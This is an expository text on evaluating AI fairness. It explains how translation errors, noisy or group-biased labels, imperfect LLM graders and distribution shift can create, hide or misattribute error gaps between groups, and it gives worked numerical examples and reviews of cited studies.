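Researchers can estimate the effect of translation errors without repairing them. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 651 machine-translated questions in European languages. It used four language models to mark the translation errors, then used regression to compare accuracy on translations with and without a marked error.

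The regression adjusts for the language, the benchmark, the model and whether that model answered the English original correctly. It also adjusts for faults in the English. For example, one original says "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation repeats the mistake. Without this adjustment, the researchers might blame the translation for a fault in the English.

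Across the four detectors, accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower when a translation error was flagged. Among questions that the model had answered correctly in English, it was 6 to 11 points lower. Keeping only those questions exaggerates any fall from English, as in the dialect example, but this comparison is between translations with and without errors, which both passed the same filter. Accuracy was also about 3.5 points lower in the full analysis when the English source had faults, but this difference was not clearly distinguishable from zero.

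These figures measure the drop on faulty questions, so the loss across a whole benchmark is smaller. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the detector, 63% of the translated answers involved a marked error, and the average drop on those was 6.8 points, which makes the overall loss about 4.3 points. The effect on a gap between two translated languages could be even smaller. If 50% of one language's questions and 75% of another's had errors, and an error lowered scores by the same 6.8 points in both, the difference in exposure would add 1.7 points to the gap.

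Thellmann and colleagues describe the analysis as correlational. Long or technical questions may be harder both to translate and to answer, and whether a model answers the English version correctly measures only part of that difficulty.

They also used the regression to predict how the models would rank if no translation had errors, and the order barely changed. But the regression assumes that an error changes the odds of a right answer by the same factor for every model, so it could hardly have predicted a large change in the ranking. A regression that let the effect differ between models would be a better test. MGSM gives some reason to expect differences, since question repairs (with the improved reader) raised Telugu scores by 9.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 4.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

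### When the error detector works better in some languages

To check the detectors, professional translators marked errors in 25 translations in each of nine languages. GPT-5.2's marks agreed best with theirs, but agreement varied from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovenian, on a scale where 1 means that both marked matching passages. This variation matters to anyone using the marks to explain a gap between languages.

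Suppose 60% of translations in both languages have errors, and a detector catches 90% of the faulty translations in Slovenian but only 50% in French, with no false alarms. It will flag 54% of Slovenian translations and 30% of French ones, so Slovenian will seem more exposed to errors. Of the translations it doesn't flag, 13% in Slovenian and 43% in French will be faulty. Models will seem to do worse on French translations presumed sound, and auditors may blame the models for errors caused by faulty translations, as they did with the imperfect blur detector.

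The published agreement scores don't show whether this happened. They measure whether the detector and the translator marked the same passages, but the regression uses only whether a translation has any marked error. GPT-5.2 agreed well with the translators overall on whether a translation had any error (0.95), but a detector that flagged every translation could also score highly if most translations contained an error. Five automatic detectors, including GPT-5.2, agreed with each other on this measure barely more than chance would predict.

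Each language had only one translator, so the low French figure might also reflect an unusually strict or lenient one. Having two people mark the same translations in each language would help separate the detector's mistakes from ordinary disagreement about what counts as an error.

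## When the labels are wrong more often for one group

Every error rate depends on reference answers, or labels, and the people and programs that supply them also make mistakes. This weakens the analogy with epidemiology, where a patient either has a disease or doesn't, whatever the record says. An AI system's error is a disagreement between the model's answer and the label, either of which may be wrong, and auditors often have no better standard for deciding which one is. In MGSM, anyone who read French could see that "2.000" meant two thousand, but many labels are much harder to check.

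*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) shows how far two expert standards can differ. Radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from the images alone, and separately labelled the written reports on the same X-rays. Of the 794 findings they marked as present in the images, 59% were absent according to the reports. Of the 618 they marked as present in the reports, 40% were absent according to the images.

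Neither standard is obviously right, because the doctors who wrote the reports knew the patients' histories. Consistent labelling doesn't show which is right either. For consolidation, a sign that something has filled the lung's air spaces, two people labelling the reports agreed almost perfectly (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but agreement between the reports and the images was only about 0.22.

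### How wrong labels change an error rate

Label noise is the general name for errors in the labels. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a true error rate *R*, and each label has a probability *h* of being wrong, whether or not the model is right. Auditors will count an error if the model is wrong and the label is right, or if the model is right and the label is wrong. If both are wrong, they agree, and the auditors count a correct answer. So:

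observed error = *R*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *R*)*h* = *R* + *h*(1 − 2*R*)

Suppose a model's true error rate is 5% in both groups, but 2% of group A's labels and 8% of group B's are wrong. On 1,000 inputs from group B, the model makes 50 mistakes. Wrong labels hide 4 of these and make 76 correct answers look like mistakes, so auditors count 122 mistakes. The same calculation gives 68 for group A. The auditors will therefore publish error rates of 6.8% for group A and 12.2% for group B, even though the model works equally well for both.

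Equal noise instead shrinks a real gap, multiplying it by 1 − 2*h*, which is another case of bias toward the null. If the true error rates are 5% and 15%, and 8% of each group's labels are wrong, the observed rates are 12.2% and 20.6%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8.4, and the ratio falls from 3 to 1.7.

Label noise also distorts how a gap is divided into parts. If 8% of group B's labels in the exposure audit were wrong, its observed error rates would be 12.2% on sharp photographs and 45.8% on blurred ones, instead of 5% and 45%. The system would seem to handle group B's sharp photographs worse than group A's, and *d* would seem smaller for B (33.6 points) than for A (40 points). Auditors would report mechanism heterogeneity in both clean error and susceptibility, although the groups differ in neither.

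### When a model repeats the labels' mistakes

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes. Without this assumption, it becomes:

observed error = *R* + *h* − 2 × (share of inputs on which model and label are both wrong)

That last share can be large, because training labels usually come from the same source as the test labels. Suppose group A's labels are perfect and 8% of group B's are wrong. One model makes independent mistakes on 5% of inputs in each group. Another has learned to repeat all of group B's label errors and also makes mistakes on a further 5% of inputs.

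| Model | True error, A | True error, B | Observed error, A | Observed error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent mistakes | 5% | 5% | 5% | 12.2% |
| Repeats the label errors | 5% | 13% | 5% | 5% |

The fair model appears to have a gap of 7.2 points, and the unfair one appears to have none. A developer who used these scores to choose the fairer model would choose the unfair one.

Attempts to make a model fairer can fail for the same reason. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give a small example in which a quarter of group B's labels are wrong and all of group A's are correct. They choose the classifier that has equal sensitivity in both groups, 50%, when measured against these labels. Measured against the true answers, its sensitivity is still 50% for group A but 67% for group B. A separate classifier for each group would have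 made no mistakes, so requiring equal sensitivity on the faulty labels harmed both groups and left their true sensitivities unequal.

Whether a model learns one group's label errors depends partly on whether it can recognise the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested this on eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient characteristic, such as sex or age. They changed 25% of one group's positive training labels to negative, then compared the resulting models with models trained on the original labels, testing both on clean data.

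They also trained classifiers to identify the group from the image, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. Where the score was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, accuracy for the mislabelled group generally fell more when the group was easier to identify.

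This makes sense because a model that can't recognise the group has to learn one rule for everyone, and the other group's correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. Chest X-rays scored above 0.9 for every characteristic tested, so models that read them are particularly likely to learn label errors that affect one group. However, the experiment changed labels at random, whereas doctors are probably more likely to miss faint signs of disease.

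### When a poor image misleads the annotator too

A blurred photograph can mislead both the model and the person who labels it. Suppose annotators in the exposure audit label every sharp photograph correctly but mislabel 20% of the blurred ones, and the model gives those photographs the same wrong labels.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred photographs | 100 | 300 |
| Model's true errors on them | 45 | 135 |
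| Errors hidden by a wrong label | 20 | 60 |
| Errors that auditors see on them | 25 | 75 |
| Errors on sharp photographs | 45 | 35 |
| Observed error rate | 7% | 11% |

The gap appears to be 4 points but is actually 8, and blur appears to add 20 points to the error rate but actually adds 40. The annotators treated both groups alike, but more of group B's photographs are blurred, so 6% of its labels are wrong, compared with 2% of group A's. Unequal exposure to blur therefore causes both the gap and the label errors that make it look half as large.

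If the annotators' mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, the observed rates would have been 9.2% and 17.6%, close to the true rates. Auditors therefore need to know how common the annotators' mistakes are and whether they coincide with the model's. One safeguard is to label each input from a better source than the model is given, such as a second photograph of the same person. Tests that add blur artificially already do this if the labels come from the unblurred originals.

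### The dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied AI models that read chest X-rays, using three public datasets with about 708,000 images in total. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients labeled as having some disease for whom the model's output was "no finding". In the only dataset that recorded race and insurance, this rate was higher for female, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The results varied somewhat between datasets, and in one from a research hospital, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates.

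Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that noise alone could not explain this. Random errors would increase both missed disease and false alarms, but groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. They also acknowledged that the labels may contain the same bias they were looking for in the models, because the labels came from programs that read doctors' reports, and doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups.

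Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in a published reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, that this weakness undermines the conclusion. The original study split each dataset at random into training and test images, so any bias in the training labels is also in the test labels. A fair model might then show a gap and an unfair one might not, as in the two-model example above.

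They also see a contradiction in blaming underdiagnosis on biased training labels. The measured gaps show underdiagnosis only if the test labels are mostly correct, but then the training labels must be mostly correct too. This is a good objection to that explanation, but a model could still underdiagnose a group for another reason, such as a shortage of training images from that group.

Bernhardt and colleagues suggest that differences in disease prevalence could produce similar results. Among women under 40 in CheXpert, one of the three datasets, 15% of white women, 14% of Asian women and 21% of Black women had no finding. Among women over 40, the figures were 7%, 9% and 9%. A model that learns that young women's X-rays are more often clear will lean toward "no finding" for them. With a single threshold for everyone, it will miss more disease in young women and raise fewer false alarms,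 the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported.

Biased test labels don't explain that pattern so easily. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients in each group are ill, and a fair model misses 10% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. Group A's labels are correct, but doctors missed the disease in 120 of group B's ill patients, so the dataset lists them as healthy.

| | Group A | Group B |
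|---|---|---|
| Labelled ill | 600 | 480 |
| Of these, model outputs "no finding" | 60 (10%) | 48 (10%) |
| Labelled healthy | 400 | 520 |
| Of these, model flags disease | 40 (10%) | 148 (28%) |

The fair model would seem to raise too many false alarms in group B, whereas the study found fewer false alarms in the groups with more missed disease. These results fit better with models that predict "no finding" too readily for those groups. The models could have learned this from biased labels or from real differences in how common disease is, and we can't tell which from the published rates. Bernhardt and colleagues state that they are not suggesting the models are fair.

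Newer studies have not settled the question. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* uses the same measure on a newer kind of model and finds a difference of about 20 points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. Disease is much more common in old age, so the same alternative explanation applies.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compared the labels of eight radiologists on 500 patients. The radiologists did not disagree much more often about any one group, and the study concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps between groups. This is some reassurance about random mistakes but little about shared ones, because the radiologists would still agree if all eight tended to miss the same disease in the same group.

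### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

The critics generalized their argument. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways a medical dataset can differ between groups, and Jones and Glocker restated them in 2025.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | Example | Remedy if the difference is unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the disease is in the data | Some groups have less access to the skin clinic that supplies the images | Collect more data or rebalance it |
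| Presentation | How the same disease looks in an image | Clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease | Collect better data |
| Annotation | How people or programs assign labels | A program labels English reports more accurately than Spanish ones | Relabel everything by one policy |

Annotation disparity corresponds closely to label noise that differs between groups. Presentation disparity is broader than any one term used for the invented audits because it includes differences in both equipment and anatomy. An old scanner that produces poor images would be unequal exposure, while anatomy that makes a disease harder to see in an equally good image would be mechanism heterogeneity. An auditor who finds a presentation disparity therefore still has to separate *p* from *a* and *d*.

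Jones and colleagues stress that data alone can't always show which disparity is present or whether it is unfair. For example, doctors may diagnose osteoporosis differently in a young and an old patient with similar scans, because the disease is more common in old age. This difference in diagnosis is an annotation disparity, but it may be medically appropriate. Auditors therefore have to decide what a label is supposed to represent before they can call it wrong.

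### Relabelling a sample from each group

The most direct remedy is to relabel a random sample from each group more carefully. The new annotators should not see the model's answers or the old labels. The sample should include inputs on which the model and the old label agree, because that is where their shared mistakes are.

Auditors could simply use the careful labels and ignore the rest, but a small sample gives an imprecise answer. With 200 inputs and a true error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 3 points. A family of methods called prediction-powered inference adds information from the old labels. One version, PPI++, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares with other corrections, works like this when applied to error rates:

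estimate = careful rate in the sample + λ × (old rate in the full set − old rate in the sample)

Suppose group B's error rate is 12.2% on all 1,000 inputs with the old labels. In a relabelled sample of 200, it is 13% with the old labels and 5.5% with the careful ones. By chance, the sample has a slightly higher apparent error rate than the full set, so the 5.5% estimate should come down a little. The value of λ that minimises the margin of error would be about 0.37 here, which gives an estimate of 5.5 + 0.37 × (12.2 − 13) = 5.2%. If the old labels were nearly useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the careful labels.

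This method doesn't require the model's mistakes to be independent of the old labels' mistakes, because it measures the model's errors directly against the careful labels. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) takes a related approach to gaps between groups, combining 500 X-rays labelled by radiologists with 64,740 unlabelled ones to compare how well a model detects enlarged hearts in women and men. Adding the unlabelled X-rays reduced the variance of the estimated gap in sensitivity by 61%.

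Both approaches assume the careful labels are correct. But Fytas and colleagues found that experts who see only the image may reach a different answer from experts who also know the patient's history. Auditors should therefore at least give annotators the same information for every group.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If auditors know how often the labels are wrong, they can correct the error rate without relabelling the test set. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which recovered the true share of blurred photographs from an imperfect detector, works for scores too. The shares are now the observed and true accuracy, sensitivity is the share of right answers that the scoring accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. When labels are wrong with the same probability *h* for right and wrong answers, the correction simplifies to:

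true error = (observed error − *h*) ÷ (1 − 2*h*)

In the first example, this gives (12.2% − 8%) ÷ 0.84 = 5% for group B and (6.8% − 2%) ÷ 0.96 = 5% for group A, so the false gap disappears.

The correction fails when the model repeats errors in the labels. The unfair model above had an observed error rate of 5% for group B, where 8% of the labels were wrong. The formula gives (5% − 8%) ÷ 0.84 = −3.6%, although the true rate is 13%. Auditors can see that a negative error rate is wrong, but with fewer shared errors the result could be positive and still much too low.

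### Limits when label error rates are unknown

Auditors who can't relabel the data can still estimate how many labels would have to be wrong to change their conclusion. A true error rate can't differ from the observed one by more than the share of wrong labels, even if the model repeats the labels' mistakes. Suppose the observed rates are 9% for group A and 17% for group B, and the auditors believe that at most 2% of A's labels and 10% of B's are wrong. The true rate is then between 7% and 11% for A and between 7% and 27% for B, so B's could be anywhere from 4 points lower than A's to 20 points higher.

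If the two groups' shares of wrong labels add up to less than the observed gap, wrong labels can't account for the whole gap. Here the shares could add up to 12 points and the gap is 8, so the auditors can't be sure that group B is worse off.

If the model's mistakes are independent of the errors in the labels, the ranges narrow to 7.3–9% for A and 8.75–17% for B. Even then, the gap could be as large as 9.7 points or very slightly reversed. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier framework that calculates such limits for several fairness measures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI graders by building limits on their error rates into the estimate.

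### AI systems as graders

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. The grader's verdict then replaces the label. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect grader can make a model look better or worse than it is. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%.

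They recommend applying the Rogan–Gladen correction and estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also graded. With this grader, a raw score of 30% and a very large test set, a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 such answers.

For a comparison between groups, auditors need separate estimates for each group. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in both English and Swahili, but the grader is worse at Swahili:

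| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the grader accepts | 95% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that the grader rejects | 90% | 85% |
| Raw score | 78% | 67% |
| Corrected with each language's own rates | 80% | 80% |
| Corrected with the English rates | 80% | 67% |

The raw gap is 11 points. Correcting each language with its own rates removes the gap, because the Swahili figure becomes (67% + 85% − 100%) ÷ (80% + 85% − 100%) = 80%, the same as English. Using the English rates for both languages instead widens the gap to 13 points.

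Fiedler found a more extreme case of this when comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33.0 points behind. Separate corrections gave a difference of −0.2 points, but with a confidence interval from −63.5 to 52.8. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points.

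Fiedler compared models rather than groups of people, but the calculation is the same. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to just over 100%, the correction divides by a number close to zero and magnifies every mistake. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each side of a comparison, and making weaker claims when that accuracy is low or differs greatly between the two sides.

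The correction can't recover a true failure rate when the grader flags no errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies AI agents that carry out transactions, using a grader that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people had identified. In one batch the grader flagged nothing, so only checks by people could show how many failures there were.

Using several graders helps less than it might seem to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared the accuracy of majority votes with what independent graders would achieve. Predictions were typically off by 8 to 9 points when they assumed independence, and were off by less than 1 point when they allowed for shared mistakes.

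### Do AI graders work equally well for every group?

Several studies suggest that AI graders don't work equally well in every language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews research that includes a test of GPT-4o as a grader of how translations handle gender. GPT-4o agreed moderately with people on whether a translation assumed someone's gender (0.42, where 0 is chance), but its agreement on overall quality was close to chance (0.03). Agreement was weaker in some languages with little training text. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (October 2026) concludes that developers should check both the grader and its instructions in each language before relying on the results.

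The way people write can also affect a grader. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation to text, then asked four AI graders to judge whether the text was biased. The graders reported more bias in the altered text. If one group's messages contain more typing errors, the grader will make mistakes more often for that group, just as the annotators did for blurred photographs. The study acknowledges that the changes may instead have revealed bias the graders had previously overlooked. It tested only English.

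One response is to adjust the grader itself. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (October 2026) considers graders that choose between two answers and report how confident they are. For each group of cases, it adjusts the grader's confidence to match, on average, how often people preferred the same answer, at both high and low confidence. Auditors could define the groups by language or dialect, but they would need enough human judgements from each one, and the adjustment may not help groups missing from those judgements.

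## How distribution shift blurs exposure and mechanism

Even with correct labels and an accurate record of every blurred photograph, auditors may be unable to tell whether an error gap between two groups comes from the inputs or from how the model handles them, because their data usually differ in several ways at once. Machine learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for differences in the inputs, in the correct answers, and in how the two are related.

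### One function for everybody

Developers rarely give a face or speech recogniser a person's group as an input. Without that information, the model processes identical inputs the same way for everyone, so its error rate on them can differ between groups only if the correct answer differs.

The correct answer for identical inputs sometimes depends on the group. For example, many people in the southern United States pronounce "pen" like "pin". If a speech recogniser receives identical recordings of this syllable and always writes "pin", it will be wrong whenever a southern speaker meant "pen" and right for speakers who pronounce the two words differently. For most photographs and longer recordings, though, identical inputs have the same correct answer in every group.

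This creates a problem for the susceptibility audit, where blurred photographs fail 25% of the time for group A and 65% of the time for group B. If the model was not told the group, B's blurred photographs must differ from A's in some way that the auditors did not record. Suppose the difference is contrast, and blur causes extra errors only in low-contrast pictures:

| Blurred photographs | Error rate, both groups | Group A | Group B |
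|---|---|---|---|
| Good contrast | 5% | 150 | 50 |
| Low contrast | 85% | 50 | 150 |
| Total errors | | 50 | 130 |

Two auditors can analyze the same photographs correctly and still explain the 8-point gap differently, depending on what they record. An auditor who records only blur will attribute the whole gap to susceptibility. If the auditor also records contrast, they will find that the system works equally well for both groups on every kind of photograph, and will attribute the whole gap to unequal exposure.

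If auditors recorded enough features, almost every mechanism difference would count as an exposure difference. This classification would not be very useful, because the recorded features would then include skin colour, accent and everything else that distinguishes the groups. A finding of mechanism heterogeneity therefore means that the system does worse for one group among inputs with the same *recorded* features, and auditors should list those features beside the result.

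### Four kinds of shift

Pfohl and colleagues analyse yes-or-no predictions and describe four simple ways in which groups can differ. In the first two, the inputs lead to the outcome, as when a person's job affects their income, while in the last two the outcome produces the inputs, as when a disease changes what a scan shows.

| Shift | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Example |
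|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The inputs | The chance of each answer for a given input | One group has more part-time workers, but people with the same job and hours earn the same |
| Outcome | The chance of each answer for a given input | The inputs | Both groups have the same jobs and hours, but employers pay one group less |
| Label | How common each answer is | The inputs that go with each answer | A disease is more common in one group but looks the same on a scan |
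| Presentation | The inputs that go with each answer | How common each answer is | A disease is equally common in both groups but shows fainter signs in one |

Real groups often differ by more than one of these shifts. Differences in annotation can also look like an outcome shift, because if doctors often miss disease in one group, that group will seem healthier than another group with the same scans.

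Even the best possible model generally has unequal error rates under all four. Suppose it errs on 10% of people whose income is easy to predict and 40% of those whose income is hard to predict, in both groups. If 20% of group A and 60% of group B are hard to predict, the error rates are 16% and 28%. No other model using the same inputs could do better for either group.

Pfohl and colleagues say that a variable explains a gap if the gap disappears once the groups have the same mix of that variable. They consider the inputs, the correct answers, and the model's scores, which are its estimated probabilities of a "yes". What explains the gap depends on the kind of shift and on whether the model knows the group:

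| Shift | Model not told the group | Best possible model told the group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Inputs (also scores, for the best possible model) | Inputs or scores |
| Label | Correct answers | Scores |
| Outcome, presentation or a mixture | None of the three | Scores |

Label shift is the easiest case to check by hand. Suppose a model has 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity in two groups of 1,000 people, and 10% of group A and 40% of group B are ill. In A, it misses 30 of the 100 ill people and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy ones, an error rate of 7.5%. In B, it misses 120 and wrongly flags 30, an error rate of 15%. Comparing the groups separately for ill and healthy people removes the gap. If the model knew each person's group, it could flag more people in B because disease is more common there. Sensitivity and specificity would then differ between the groups, and comparing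 people with the same true diagnosis would no longer remove the gap.

Comparing people by score works for the best model that knows their group, because a score of 30% then means a 30% chance of "yes" in either group. Any remaining error gap comes from one group having more people with middling scores, whose outcomes are hard to predict.

Jones and colleagues point out that when a disease presents differently across groups, it may not be equally predictable in all of them. They conclude that a performance gap alone is unlikely to be a meaningful measure of algorithmic bias.

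### Comparing a group with a weighted population

Pfohl and colleagues turn this into a test. The method of Cai and colleagues compares two groups on the inputs they share, whereas this one compares each group with the whole population, weighted to resemble that group:

1. Choose a control variable, such as the inputs, and calculate the group's ordinary error rate.
2. Train a second classifier to estimate, from the control variable, the probability that a case belongs to the group.
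3. Weight every case in the population, including the group's own, by that probability.
4. Calculate the weighted population's error rate.
5. Subtract it from the group's error rate. If the control variable explains the gap, the result should be zero, apart from sampling error.

In the income example, with 1,000 people per group, group B's error rate is 28% and the population's is 22%. Group B has one-third of the 1,200 easy cases and three-quarters of the 800 hard cases. Weighting each case in the population by group B's share of its type gives totals of 400 easy and 600 hard cases, the same mix as in group B. The population's weighted error rate is 28%, so its difference from group B's rate is zero.

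The result is better for detecting a difference than for measuring its size, because the population that group B is compared with includes B itself. Suppose the model instead errs on 50% of B's hard cases and 40% of A's. B's error rate is then 34%, and A's would be 28% with the same mix of cases, a difference of 6 points. But B makes up most of the hard cases in the weighted population, so that population's error rate is 32.5% and the test gives a difference of only 1.5 points.

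Pfohl and colleagues applied the test to two prediction tasks using Californian census data. The first was whether an adult earned more than $50,000 a year, as 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people in the data did. The second was whether someone aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance, as 51% of Black people and 29% of Asian people in that group did.

For income, adding race or ethnicity as an input improved the model's predictions only slightly, and the other inputs explained more of the gaps. This is roughly what covariate shift would produce. For insurance, adding it improved predictions for nearly every group, and the other inputs generally did not explain the gaps. People with the same recorded characteristics therefore had different chances of being insured.

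The insurance result does not show what causes the difference. Household size may be a factor because it affects Medicaid eligibility but was not an input. If it explains the difference, recording it would move the difference from mechanism to exposure. White people made up 43% of the income data, so the test would understate any remaining difference for them in particular.

### A fully explained gap does not clear the model

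Pfohl and colleagues warn that under covariate shift, the inputs fully explain the gap of any model that does not know the group, however bad the model is. The model's output and the probability that each answer is correct both depend only on the input, so the groups have equal error rates at every input, and even a model that always answered "yes" would pass this test.

The exposure audit has the same weakness. The system errs on 45% of blurred photographs in both groups, and the decomposition attributes the whole 8-point gap to blur. But the developer may have trained the system on very few blurred photographs. If training on more of them reduced that error rate to 15%, the groups' overall error rates would fall from 9% and 17% to 6% and 8%, and the gap would shrink from 8 points to 2. Attributing a gap to exposure therefore does not mean that better photographs are the only remedy, or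 that the developer did a good job.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a division that addresses this. They split each group's expected error into three parts with different remedies:

- noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded inputs, and reducing it requires measuring more variables;
- bias comes from a type of model that cannot fit the group's data well, and reducing it requires a different type;
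- variance comes from dependence on the particular training sample, and collecting more training data may reduce it.

A gap can come from a difference in any of the three. To predict the benefit of more data, Chen and colleagues train the model on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error rate:

error rate = α × *n*^(−β) + δ

Here *n* is the number of training examples, α and β describe how fast the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose α is 200 percentage points, β is 0.5 and δ is 5 points for both groups. Error rates are then 7% for group A, which has 10,000 training examples, and 15% for group B, which has 400. Collecting another 1,200 examples from B would lower its rate to 10%, and with enough further examples the original 8-point gap would disappear.

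δ is hard to estimate because the other term dominates at ordinary sample sizes. Noise and bias are also hard to separate when the inputs are complex. Comparing two models on the same data helps because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

Adding data is also a less reliable remedy than the curve suggests, because new examples may not resemble the old ones. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding patients from any hospital improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but generally reduced it for patients in the "Other" category. At another, the models did worse for some groups even when the extra patients came from the same hospital.

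Neither increasing a group's share of the training data nor choosing hospitals with similar patients reliably improved accuracy for that group. Each test set had only 400 patients, so the results for small groups are noisy and the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it is good evidence against assuming that more examples from a group will fix its error rate.

Tan and colleagues found a stronger link with the gap between the model's share of positive predictions and the true share. Part of that link is arithmetic, because a model that predicts "yes" for 30% of patients when the true figure is 10% must be wrong about at least 20% of them. The best results came from combining extra data with recalibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities to match observed outcomes.

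### When the input reveals the group

A model does not need group labels as input if it can infer the group from other data. For example, a classifier can identify a patient's sex, age group or race quite accurately from a chest X-ray. Jones and Glocker use a standard rule of probability to show that, for a given input, the overall chance of disease is the average of the chances in each group, weighted by how likely the input is to have come from that group.

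Suppose patients with certain signs on an X-ray have a 20% chance of disease in group A and a 60% chance in group B. If the groups are equally common among these patients and the X-ray contains no information about group, the best risk estimate is 40% for all of them. If another feature of the X-ray makes it 95% likely that a patient is from group B, the best estimate for that patient is 58%. A single model can therefore use such features to effectively apply a separate rule to each group.

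If the input identifies the group almost perfectly, the weighted comparison cannot detect a mechanism difference. The second classifier gives group B's cases weights close to 1 and everyone else's weights close to 0, so the weighted population is just group B. A system that made errors on 5% of A's X-rays and 40% of B's would show a difference of about zero for both groups. Auditors would conclude that the inputs explain the gap, although they had only compared each group with itself.

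Checking how well the control variable predicts the group would expose this problem, and controlling only for recorded defects instead of the whole image would make it less likely. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests an auditing method for clinical risk models, lists other reasons to distrust an audit that finds no disparity. The audit may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small for the test to detect anything. In either case, the output would look the same as if there were no disparity.

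Developers sometimes respond by training a model to discard information about the group. Jones and Glocker prove that, when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, this cannot remove group information the model would otherwise use without also losing information relevant to the answer. Discarding group information may help when the training data contain a bias that will be absent in use, so the developer needs to know how the training data differ from the data the model will receive in use.

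### When the sample is selective

Selection can create a mechanism difference that does not exist in the population. Suppose 1,000 people in each group have the same recorded characteristics, and 40% of them are ill in both groups. A hospital's dataset includes 80% of the healthy people in each group, 50% of A's ill people and 25% of B's, perhaps because B has less access to the hospital. (These are the selection rates from one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations.)

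| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people in the dataset | 200 | 100 |
| Healthy people in the dataset | 480 | 480 |
| Share who are ill | 29% | 17% |

The dataset seems to show an outcome shift, with group B healthier than group A for the same inputs. A model trained on it would underestimate disease in both groups, and more so in group B if it knew or could infer the group. Testing the model on other patients from the same dataset would not reveal the mistake, because those patients were selected in the same way.

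The damage depends on how people are selected into the data. If selection depends only on the inputs or the group, the best model that takes group into account still gives correct probabilities in the full population. If selection depends only on the correct answer, the probabilities are wrong, but a given score still corresponds to the same true probability in every group. If selection depends on the answer together with the inputs or the group, as in this example, neither result is guaranteed. Average error rates can change in all three cases. Auditors therefore need outside information, such as how many ill people in each group never reach the hospital.

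### When the parts do not carry over

A decomposition can also be accurate for the audited photographs and still give a wrong forecast. In the example with cameras and retraining, the system erred on 5% of group B's sharp photographs and 45% of its blurred ones. The formula therefore predicted that better cameras would lower B's error rate from 17% to 9% by cutting its share of blurred photographs from 30% to 10%.

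The prediction assumes the remaining blurred photographs are as difficult as the original ones were on average. But new cameras may mostly remove slight blur, leaving the pictures of people moving quickly in dark rooms. If the remaining blurred photographs fail 60% of the time, the error rate will be:

90% × 5% + 10% × 60% = 10.5%

The cameras would prevent 65 errors per 1,000 photographs instead of the predicted 80. A different remedy could do better than predicted. If a prompt to retake bad pictures removed the worst blur, and the remaining blurred photographs failed only 15% of the time, the error rate would be 6%.

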